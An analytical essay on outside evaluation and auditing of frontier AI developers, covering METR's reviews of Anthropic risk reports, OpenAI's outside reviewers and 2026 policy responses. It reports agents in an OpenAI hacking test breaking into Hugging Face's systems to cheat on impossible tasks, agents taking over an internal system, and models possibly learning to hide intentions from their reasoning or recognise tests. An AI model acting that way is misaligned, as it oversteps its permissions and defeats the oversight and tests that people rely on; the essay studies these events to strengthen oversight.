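A reviewer who reports a weak safeguard six weeks before a release gives engineers time to repair it. If the same report comes two days before, the company may have already promised the model to customers, and managers would have to reverse a decision they have defended. METR's advice on gpt-oss-120b came early enough for OpenAI to rerun some tests.

Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is too late. Some of the worst risks arise while the company is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a model with unintended aims might tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on procedures that a test of the model alone does not cover, such as whether the company monitors every use and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Finally, models can recognise that they are being tested, so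 good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

A test at the end of development also comes too late to change how the model was trained. The company can add a filter or delay the release, but if training rewarded deception, the company would have to repeat months of work to remove the cause.

Evaluators could start testing earlier without testing continuously. The UK AI Security Institute describes testing at points when the risk is likely to have risen. These include when a model in training scores higher than the best earlier models on general tests, when a developer connects a released model to new tools, and when outside research makes existing models more capable.

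An evaluator who gets access earlier, while a model is still in training, also sees design choices that competitors would like to copy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets to protect too. If a developer sees the test questions, it could train its model to answer them, and the test would no longer measure anything useful.

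Apollo Research proposes that an outsider examine the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. This protects the developer's secrets, but readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders can. It argues that specialists in deceptive behaviour could make up for this by spreading their research across several developers. That would work only if such reviews became normal practice.

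Early test results can also go out of date. Further training may remove a fault or create a new one, so a model that passes in March needs another test in June. Each round of testing takes time from the engineers who prepare the data and answer questions.

### Publishing on a known date

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the company privately and say when they will publish. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organization that handles such reports, has traditionally allowed 45 days. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, allows 90. Both can make exceptions, but the company knows from the start that it can't keep the flaw quiet by ignoring the report.

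Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT and the website SecurityFocus to study how quickly companies released patches for software flaws. Once a flaw was public, a company was almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment as it was while the flaw was secret. For example, if a company had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day while the flaw was secret, the patch would take 100 days on average. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, the average would fall to 40 days.

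Companies patched severe flaws faster and flaws that CERT had not handled more slowly. CERT may have had better contacts at the companies, or it may have taken on the more important flaws. Selection could also have affected the main result, since the published flaws were not chosen at random. The study also measured what happened after publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to make companies act before then.

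Project Zero's own figures are more relevant to that question. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) counts 376 flaws that the team reported under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. Companies had fixed 93% of them. Fixes took an average of 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. But the figures include no comparison group of flaws without a deadline, and companies were probably also getting faster for other reasons.

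American regulators use a deadline differently with accounting firms. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board publishes its findings about individual audits that fell short, but it initially withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality control, meaning how the firm trains, supervises and checks its auditors. If the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within twelve months, the criticisms stay secret permanently. Otherwise, the board publishes them.

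An accounting firm can therefore prevent publication by fixing the problem, whereas a software company can only make sure a patch is ready in time. This gives accounting firms a stronger reason to cooperate. The disadvantage is that clients of a firm that complied never learn what was wrong.

Two studies suggest that clients want to know about criticisms of an audit firm's quality control. Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another and published opinions on quality control. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that clients did not seem to consider the new board's public reports informative about quality, and concluded that the public knew much less about audit firms than before. Nagy (2014), in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, found that firms lost market share after criticisms of their quality control became public.

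So the threat of publication appears to be real, but neither study shows that it makes firms fix problems faster. The rule applies to every firm the board inspects, so there are no similar exempt firms to compare them with. The public may also wait longer than the twelve months a firm has to act. The board sent its criticisms to Deloitte in May 2008 and published them in October 2011, the first time it had published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms.

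A reviewer of AI developers could borrow from both schemes by giving the company a private period to respond, then publishing the finding along with what the company had done. This would work well for a missing test or a broken safeguard, because someone can check at the deadline whether the fix works. It would work less well for a complaint that managers discourage dissent, since a company can't show in 90 days that its culture has changed. The reviewer would also need a contract that lets it publish, because a deadline puts little pressure on a developer that can remove whatever it likes from the finding.

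### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's computer systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

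The following dates include the warnings that came before the break-in and the promises that came after it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system, and takes it offline |
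| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, tells Hugging Face and informs the public |
| 29 July | OpenAI and METR agree on an outside inquiry |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise outside evaluators much deeper access |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
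| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside groups |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord |

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates of the early warnings. It also describes the model that drove most of the attack as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. This supports Apollo's argument, because a review of models awaiting release would not have covered the prototype.

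However, early access alone might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's staff first saw signs of trouble more than seven weeks before the company understood what was happening, earlier than most outside evaluators could hope to see them. Employees also reportedly warned executives, but this did not stop the tests. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents had not grasped the message board's significance.

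An evaluator inside the company would have needed a way to reach someone who could stop the test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations done inside a company may accomplish little if their findings have little influence on its decisions.

### METR's inquiry

OpenAI reached its agreement with METR ten days after detecting the activity, while its own investigation was still under way. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

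The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR questioned in its first draft how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited the team back. After METR pointed out in a second draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 records, some of them already in the first set. It chose these with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

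OpenAI acted on two criticisms in just over two weeks. Both were easy to satisfy because the company already had the records and had asked for the inquiry. They also came before anyone had published a conclusion, so OpenAI could supply better evidence without publicly admitting that its first evidence was inadequate.

METR's inquiry covered only seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request. It did not assess the practices that had allowed that behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well the company had investigated, or whether its planned repairs would work. It also excluded the improvised message boards that agents had used in training since May.

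OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what METR disclosed in the report. For example, METR disclosed that OpenAI had limited the public report to 30 word-for-word quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased others.

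METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this worry had affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. An evaluator that arrives during a crisis depends on the company's goodwill for evidence and may want to be invited back.

### The promises of September

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on developers to improve AI more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Anthropic would also give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found.

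OpenAI's next announcement, ten days later, was less definite. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partners, set no terms, and said only that evaluators might work in its offices for the most sensitive projects. Anthropic had by then named a paid partner, the consulting firm Accenture. When OpenAI signed with four groups in November, the access was again narrower than Altman had promised.

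The company's commitment may have weakened as the shock wore off. But promises like this often narrow even if nobody has changed their mind, because after an executive promises "employee-level" access, lawyers and security staff have to decide which files, rooms and conversations that includes. NPR quoted OpenAI as saying that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

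On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI, by then part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether the controls work, and set up board committees to examine the results. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

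*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised them before. Anyone counting the accord as a response to criticism would have to leave those steps out.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor safety, and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has started. But the commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observed that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline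 by signing a contract. Under the accounting board's rule, by contrast, the board publishes its criticism if a firm does too little within the year.

### Did the break-in cause the change?

The break-in clearly led to METR's inquiry, which examined it and began within days of its discovery. It is less clear how much the break-in contributed to the September promises and the agreements that followed. NPR reported that Altman made his promise after details of the attack had shaken the field, but also after Anthropic had said it would set up a similar programme.

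Competition explains the timing of Altman's promise better than the break-in does. OpenAI had known about the attack for almost eight weeks, and Altman spoke on the day Anthropic made its own pledge. But competition doesn't explain why Anthropic moved first, or why both companies chose to offer outsiders access rather than, for example, publish more of their own tests.

That choice fits the break-in well, since it showed that serious problems can arise before a model is finished. Amodei's reasons were broader. The first concern he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer. Even before the break-in, he had been pressing governments to act. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that political institutions were far too slow for the technology.

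Lawsuits and new laws are another possible cause. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with evaluators, so the suit can't have caused the September promises, although OpenAI's lawyers may have expected it. Political pressure had started earlier. On 2 August, the European Union gained the power to enforce its rules on frontier AI, and later that month members of Congress were questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) presents the accord as the White House's answer to louder calls for regulation.

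OpenAI itself linked the November agreements to the accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's promise. By the end of October the companies had a further reason to show progress. Representative Casar was saying that Democrats would call AI chief executives before Congress if they won the House, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

However, the political pressure was not wholly separate from the break-in, which gave lawmakers an example when they were asking about security failures. If the break-in led to hearings and a lawsuit, and these led OpenAI to let evaluators in, it was still an indirect cause. The European rules, by contrast, would have taken effect in August anyway.

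Anthropic's planned share sale could have made the company more or less open to outside scrutiny. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that the company was seeking a $2 trillion valuation when it called for a slowdown. Outside evaluators might reassure investors who fear an accident or strict new laws. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, read the company's paperwork for the sale as a sign that it was worried about regulation. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slower race.

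But investors usually pay for growth, and a promise to slow down could deter them. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the promises had unsettled some customers and that their effect on the share sales was unclear. The sale also can't explain OpenAI's behaviour in the same way, because Altman was calling a stock market listing "ill-advised" at the time.

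METR argued as early as January 2025 that testing models only before public release was not enough. Developers did not promise employee-level access then, but two did within two months of the break-in. The argument was much the same, so something else must have changed, and the break-in is an obvious candidate. Yet AI had also become far more capable in those 20 months, and developers had already begun to open up. In February and March 2026, months before the break-in, four of them let METR assess the agents they used internally.

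The break-in therefore probably sped up a change that had already begun. It did not make OpenAI more open in every way, since within three months the company dismissed Korbak, METR's technical contact for the inquiry.

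## Working with the developer on the changes

A reviewer can show the developer a draft instead of a finished report, ask about anything unclear, give the company time to correct its own work, and then publish a record of what changed. This lets the developer point out the reviewer's mistakes before they become public, and lets the staff who would have to make a change help shape it. But a reviewer who works closely with a company for weeks may start to see things as the company does.

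### Research on the use of evaluations

People who evaluate schools, health programmes and other public services have long studied why managers ignore so many of their reports. They distinguish several ways that managers use an evaluation. A manager may change a decision because of it, come to understand the programme differently, or cite it to justify a decision already made. Managers can also learn something just by taking part, before the evaluator has reached any finding, which evaluators call process use.

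In *Research on Evaluation Use* (2009), Johnson, Greenseid and colleagues reviewed 41 empirical studies from 1986 to 2005. They sorted the findings with an older list of factors that affect the use of evaluations, such as their quality, and had to add a category for the involvement of people with a stake in the results. They concluded that contact and communication between evaluators and their clients were critical to meaningful use.

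This is weaker evidence than the medical trials of feedback. Many of the studies were surveys or case studies, which can't show what would have happened without the involvement. Managers who already want to change may also be more willing to spend time with an evaluator, so involvement could be a sign of willingness to change rather than its cause. "Use" is also broader than uptake, because it includes a manager understanding the programme better even if nothing in the programme changes.

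### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed all or part of three Anthropic risk reports between August 2025 and May 2026. Each time, Anthropic shared confidential material and answered questions before METR published. METR called an issue minor if it was very unlikely to affect the report's conclusion, significant if it raised real doubt about a claim, and critical if it would probably overturn the conclusion. METR published no critical issues in the three reviews.

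| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Training may have encouraged models to hide harmful reasoning | Weak evidence about the model's aims and abilities | A missing survey answer counted as a "no" |
| Anthropic's response | Investigated and confirmed the problem | Answered questions and revised the report | Supplied the details that revealed the error |
| Change | Corrected the report and changed how it trained newer models | Rewrote several arguments | METR expected a corrected sentence |
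| Still disputed | Whether a model could hide bad motives without writing them down | Whether the tests would work on a model that recognised them | Whether the survey could support the conclusion at all |

### October 2025: a misunderstanding about training

In its first report, a pilot, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, for example by secretly undermining safety research. It called the risk of a resulting catastrophe very low but not negligible.

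Part of the argument depended on the models' chain of thought. If a model plans something harmful, staff or monitoring software may be able to read the plan there. But a model penalised in training for expressing bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning and act on them anyway.

METR therefore sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including several about how the company had trained this reasoning. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged "internal miscommunications" on the subject, which became clear only because of METR's questions.

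This is a good example of process use, since Anthropic discovered the problem while preparing an answer. METR hadn't accused anyone, so Anthropic had little reason to be defensive. The problem would also have been hard to find by testing the finished models, because a test can't easily distinguish a model with no bad intentions from one that has learned not to mention them.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers against what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR wanted to interview people who had not seen the official answers, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is useful, but one interview provides little assurance.

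An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, and some of those were new. Anthropic rewrote the passages on reasoning and reported that it had moved away from this kind of training pressure in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said the work with METR "helped accelerate some changes in our practices". The word "accelerate" suggests that some of the changes were already coming, so it is safer to credit METR with speeding them up than with causing them.

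Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they largely agreed with METR and with a parallel review by an internal team, but did not endorse every concern. They thought more discussion could have resolved some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for it. In one remaining disagreement, Anthropic argued that a model could not carry out a complicated deception without visible reasoning, and METR replied that simple thoughts, such as recognising a test, might not need any.

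### March 2026: two versions of one report

The next review covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared a draft of its sabotage report on 11 February 2026, and METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic delivered a revised report six days later, which METR also reviewed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February version, made two main objections. The first was that the model might have behaved well because it recognised that Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial. METR also pointed to bad behaviour that had appeared elsewhere, such as cheating on tasks. The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do and relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees.

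In its review of the March version, METR (2026) removed two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the source of dangerous aims, although other stages of training could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly stated, in a form that a test could disprove, which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

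Anthropic could address both by rewriting its argument. Most of the remaining changes would have required new experiments or safeguards. METR wanted the company to measure how often the model recognised a test and how this affected its behaviour. It also recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. Rated companies also tend to make the easier changes first, but six days is too short a time to conclude that Anthropic was unwilling to make the others.

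Some of Anthropic's answers never appeared in its report. For example, Anthropic had written that the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR asked why, and dropped the issue after Anthropic explained privately. Readers can see that METR was satisfied, but they can't judge the explanation.

Private answers can also raise new doubts. METR learned that one of Anthropic's sabotage experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

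### May 2026: a missing answer

The third review covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about AI automating scientific research. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low because Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate AI research, an ability the company treated as an early sign of danger in other fields. The main evidence was again the staff survey, which had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

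Anthropic summarised the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4 ..." Five of the 16 had at first given answers that suggested otherwise. Anthropic contacted them, and four then said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that the fifth had clearly been answering a different question. That participant never gave a direct answer to this one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that Anthropic had no basis for counting this person as a "no".

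METR had made a similar mistake. In its March review, it criticised how Anthropic had followed up with the five employees, but wrote that all five had changed their answers. It learned about the missing answer only when it looked at the survey again and received more details from Anthropic. A reviewer who depends on the developer's account can repeat the developer's errors, and a second look at the same evidence can be worthwhile.

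The missing answer affected only one person in 16. A larger problem was that the survey's lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1%. Anthropic had also told staff, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to help rule out a danger threshold. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, surveying more people and wording the questions more neutrally.

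On 27 April, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original covered the risk report as it stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence about the survey and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. METR therefore dropped one significant issue and one minor one from that version, leaving four significant and three minor. METR (2026) promised a further review if the public text contained changes that affected its opinion.

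METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model, Opus 4.6, and on the absence of public reports that it had automated any important field of research, although people had been using it for months. The flaws in Anthropic's argument would not have justified calling the risk high.

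This kind of cooperation improves only the parts of a report that the reviewer examines. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The company explained that it had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models when it wrote the February report. METR had reviewed the section on automated research but not the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so even a perfect review of that section could have missed the omission.

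### OpenAI's outside reviewers

OpenAI worked with reviewers in a more limited way before it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Besides METR, it consulted SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Daniel Kang, an independent expert. The reviewers read an early draft of OpenAI's paper and confidential details of its experiments, and had a one-hour question session with the people who wrote the paper. OpenAI said it asked them to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary computing infrastructure and expertise.

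OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers. It acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For example, it replaced an outdated virology test and built a new test of a model's ability to find mistakes in laboratory work. Scientists based the new test on 52 procedures they had used themselves and that were not online, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

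OpenAI published its reasons for declining the three urgent recommendations.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| In every test, give the model several attempts and use the best one | It had tried this in some experiments and expected little more from repeating everything |
| Stop using the biology test ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is dangerous | The test gave information that no other test did, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope |
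| Measure how far an open model could fill the gaps when closed models refuse to answer | Closed models had rarely refused the harmless substitute tasks used in testing, so the comparison would reveal little |

OpenAI gave reasons for these rejections. The first is the easiest to dispute because it relies on a prediction about experiments that OpenAI did not run. The second shows that a developer sometimes can't satisfy everyone, since one reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA, while METR wanted it to check the test more thoroughly and justify using it. The model card does not explain why OpenAI declined the other eight recommendations, although METR confirms that OpenAI gave reviewers its reasons.

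The published counts don't quite match. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. METR marked six of its own as highly urgent, so even if all five of the others were urgent, the total would be 11, but OpenAI counted 12. OpenAI may have split or merged some recommendations, or graded their urgency differently. A numbered public list with each reviewer's original wording would have resolved the discrepancy.

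OpenAI's count of implemented METR recommendations may have been one higher than METR's because OpenAI included the request to clarify its danger criteria. OpenAI also reported adding graphs of how performance improved with more attempts on both biology and hacking tests. In the published paper, METR found such graphs for only one test, but it still marked the recommendation as implemented.

An early version of OpenAI's guidelines for the review invited suggestions for reducing the danger as well as for measuring it, but the final guidelines covered only measurement. OpenAI did not adopt METR's one suggestion for a safeguard. The reviewers therefore helped improve the evidence about the model but had little influence on the model itself. After the changes, OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even a maliciously retrained version stayed below the "High" threshold.

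### Checking again later

Anthropic's training problem came back after the company had agreed to change its practice. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes two later technical errors. One exposed the written reasoning of Opus 4.6 to the system that scored its behaviour in a very small share of training episodes, mostly near the end of training. The other affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. These errors could have taught the models to keep bad intentions out of their reasoning, the same problem that had come to light through METR's questions in 2025.

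In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic itself reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Their effect on the models is uncertain. One reader of the essay replied that most of the affected tasks were things like office work, where the scoring system would have had no need to take the model's reasoning into account. According to the essay, it probably did.

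Anthropic seems to have changed its intentions in 2025 without building a reliable way to carry them out, so the later errors do not show that its agreement that year was symbolic. The essay estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a process to usually catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks. A reviewer who returned a few months after the first review could have asked whether such a process existed.

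The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, does this kind of follow-up routinely. It sends agencies a draft for comment and usually prints their replies in the final report. It then lists each recommendation on its website and, even if the agency agrees with it, keeps it open until GAO staff have evidence that the agency has acted or conclude that it won't.

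GAO calculates its main implementation rate four years after making recommendations, because large agencies often need that long to carry them out. By fiscal year 2023, agencies had carried out 75% of the recommendations GAO made in 2019, below its target of 80%. Comparing this rate with the 50% that OpenAI adopted would be misleading, because OpenAI had weeks instead of years and had excluded slow requests from the start. GAO's rate also includes changes that agencies would have made anyway, so it does not measure uptake.

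Four years is too long for AI developers, who may replace a model within months. But a reviewer could copy the public list and check it every few months. The entries below are illustrations based on METR's reviews, and each gives the status that the evidence supported at the time shown.

| Request | Status | Evidence needed to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic avoids unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning | Reopened after the errors affecting Mythos Preview | Checks of training samples confirm that the scoring system cannot see the reasoning |
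| Anthropic corrects its summary of the staff survey | Open in April 2026 | The corrected sentence appears in the public report |
| OpenAI publishes clear criteria for rating a model "High" | Partly addressed in October 2025 | An outsider can apply the criteria to a test result |

The first entry shows why it helps to be able to reopen a recommendation. If METR had closed it in 2025 and never checked it again, a count of completed recommendations would still include it.

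### Reviewers who judge their own work

A reviewer that helps write a fix may later be judging its own work. Accountants call this a self-review threat. In May 2026, METR proposed a more accurate sentence about the staff survey, then removed the issue from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to make the correction. A reviewer in this position has a reason to approve the new text, because finding fault with it could mean admitting that its own advice was poor.

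The number of remaining issues can also fall without anything becoming safer. Anthropic said its edits during the 2025 review were meant to describe the existing situation more clearly, not to add safeguards. A clearer report helps readers judge the risk, but someone who saw only the drop from six significant issues to three might think Anthropic had halved its safety problems.

METR has responded by publishing its reviews of both the original and the revision. METR (2026) did this for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and advised readers to rely on the review of the first version. It did the same in May. Each updated review lists the issues METR removed and explains why, so readers can judge whether the revision dealt with them. This was an improvement on October 2025, when METR published only the final version of its review and gave the number of earlier issues without listing them all.

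Publishing both versions exposes the problem but doesn't remove it. Readers still can't check the issues that Anthropic resolved through private correspondence. Anthropic also had the right to veto both 2026 reviews, so the public saw the original criticisms only because the company allowed it. METR wants to limit this right to removing sensitive information. It already went further in its early 2026 pilot, which gave the four developers no right to approve its industry-wide report.

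Reviewers could reduce the conflict by describing what has to be true after a change and leaving the wording to the developer. METR could have asked Anthropic to state how many employees answered the question without drafting the sentence. But feedback seems to work better when it includes a suggested action, so vaguer advice might protect the reviewer's independence but lead to fewer changes. It may be better to keep the specific suggestion and have someone else check the result. Any reader could check a survey sentence, but to check a change in how a company trains its models, the second reviewer would need access to the same confidential evidence as the first.

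## Third-party audits: access, pay and the right to publish

The contract between a developer and an outside evaluator can largely determine an audit's result before anyone examines a model. Evaluators can't find a fault in records they never see. If the developer pays them or can edit their report, readers have less reason to trust a favourable conclusion. And if they can't publish a finding, managers can quietly ignore it.

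### What an audit would check

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a standard for frontier AI audits, in which an independent body uses confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judges the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, including models that only staff use and how managers make safety decisions.

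The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

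Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse if any assumption stopped being true. For example, a conclusion about a model's safeguards might lapse when the developer retrained the model.

The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if audits became standard. But the paper also proposes requiring evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and making people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor.

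### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Many polluting plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help, and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For two years, about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, followed new rules:

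- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the plant.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually too high.

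The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. Since the researchers had assigned the plants at random, this difference is a direct estimate of how much the plants acted on the audits. Nobody has such an estimate for AI developers.

The new rules took effect together, so the experiment can't show whether the choice of auditor, the fee or the repeated measurements mattered most. The auditors also had numerical limits and a regulator that could punish violations, whereas AI evaluators have few agreed limits and often no regulator that acts on their reports. The experiment is good evidence that auditors report too favorably on clients who choose and pay them, but weaker evidence that independent auditors would make AI companies safer.

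AI developers still choose their own evaluators. METR and Transluce avoid the fee problem by taking no payment for this work, though they accept free use of the models. They need the developer's permission to evaluate its models again, and METR acknowledged this concern in its Hugging Face inquiry. Nobody routinely repeats their measurements the way technicians repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat.

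Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The company would prefer a pooled fund or a government to pay them in the long run, but neither source of money exists yet, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its managers may still not want to endanger such a large partnership.

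Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a nonprofit body, modelled on the American accounting board, that could take away an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could discourage inaccurate AI audits, as the repeated measurements did for pollution audits in Gujarat.

### The agreements of 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company hardware, desks and the use of internal tools. 春夏冬 describes three tiers in Anthropic's scheme. Evaluators in the lowest tier see only what Anthropic selects for a narrow question and need its approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the top tier, which has the same publication rights and much deeper access.

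OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later.

| Developer and evaluator | Access | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team has, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Promised as permanent | None |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Tests of models, alignment and safeguards, with less information than METR gets | Five-year investment plan | Anthropic pays |
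| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Four months | Apollo usually charges a market price |
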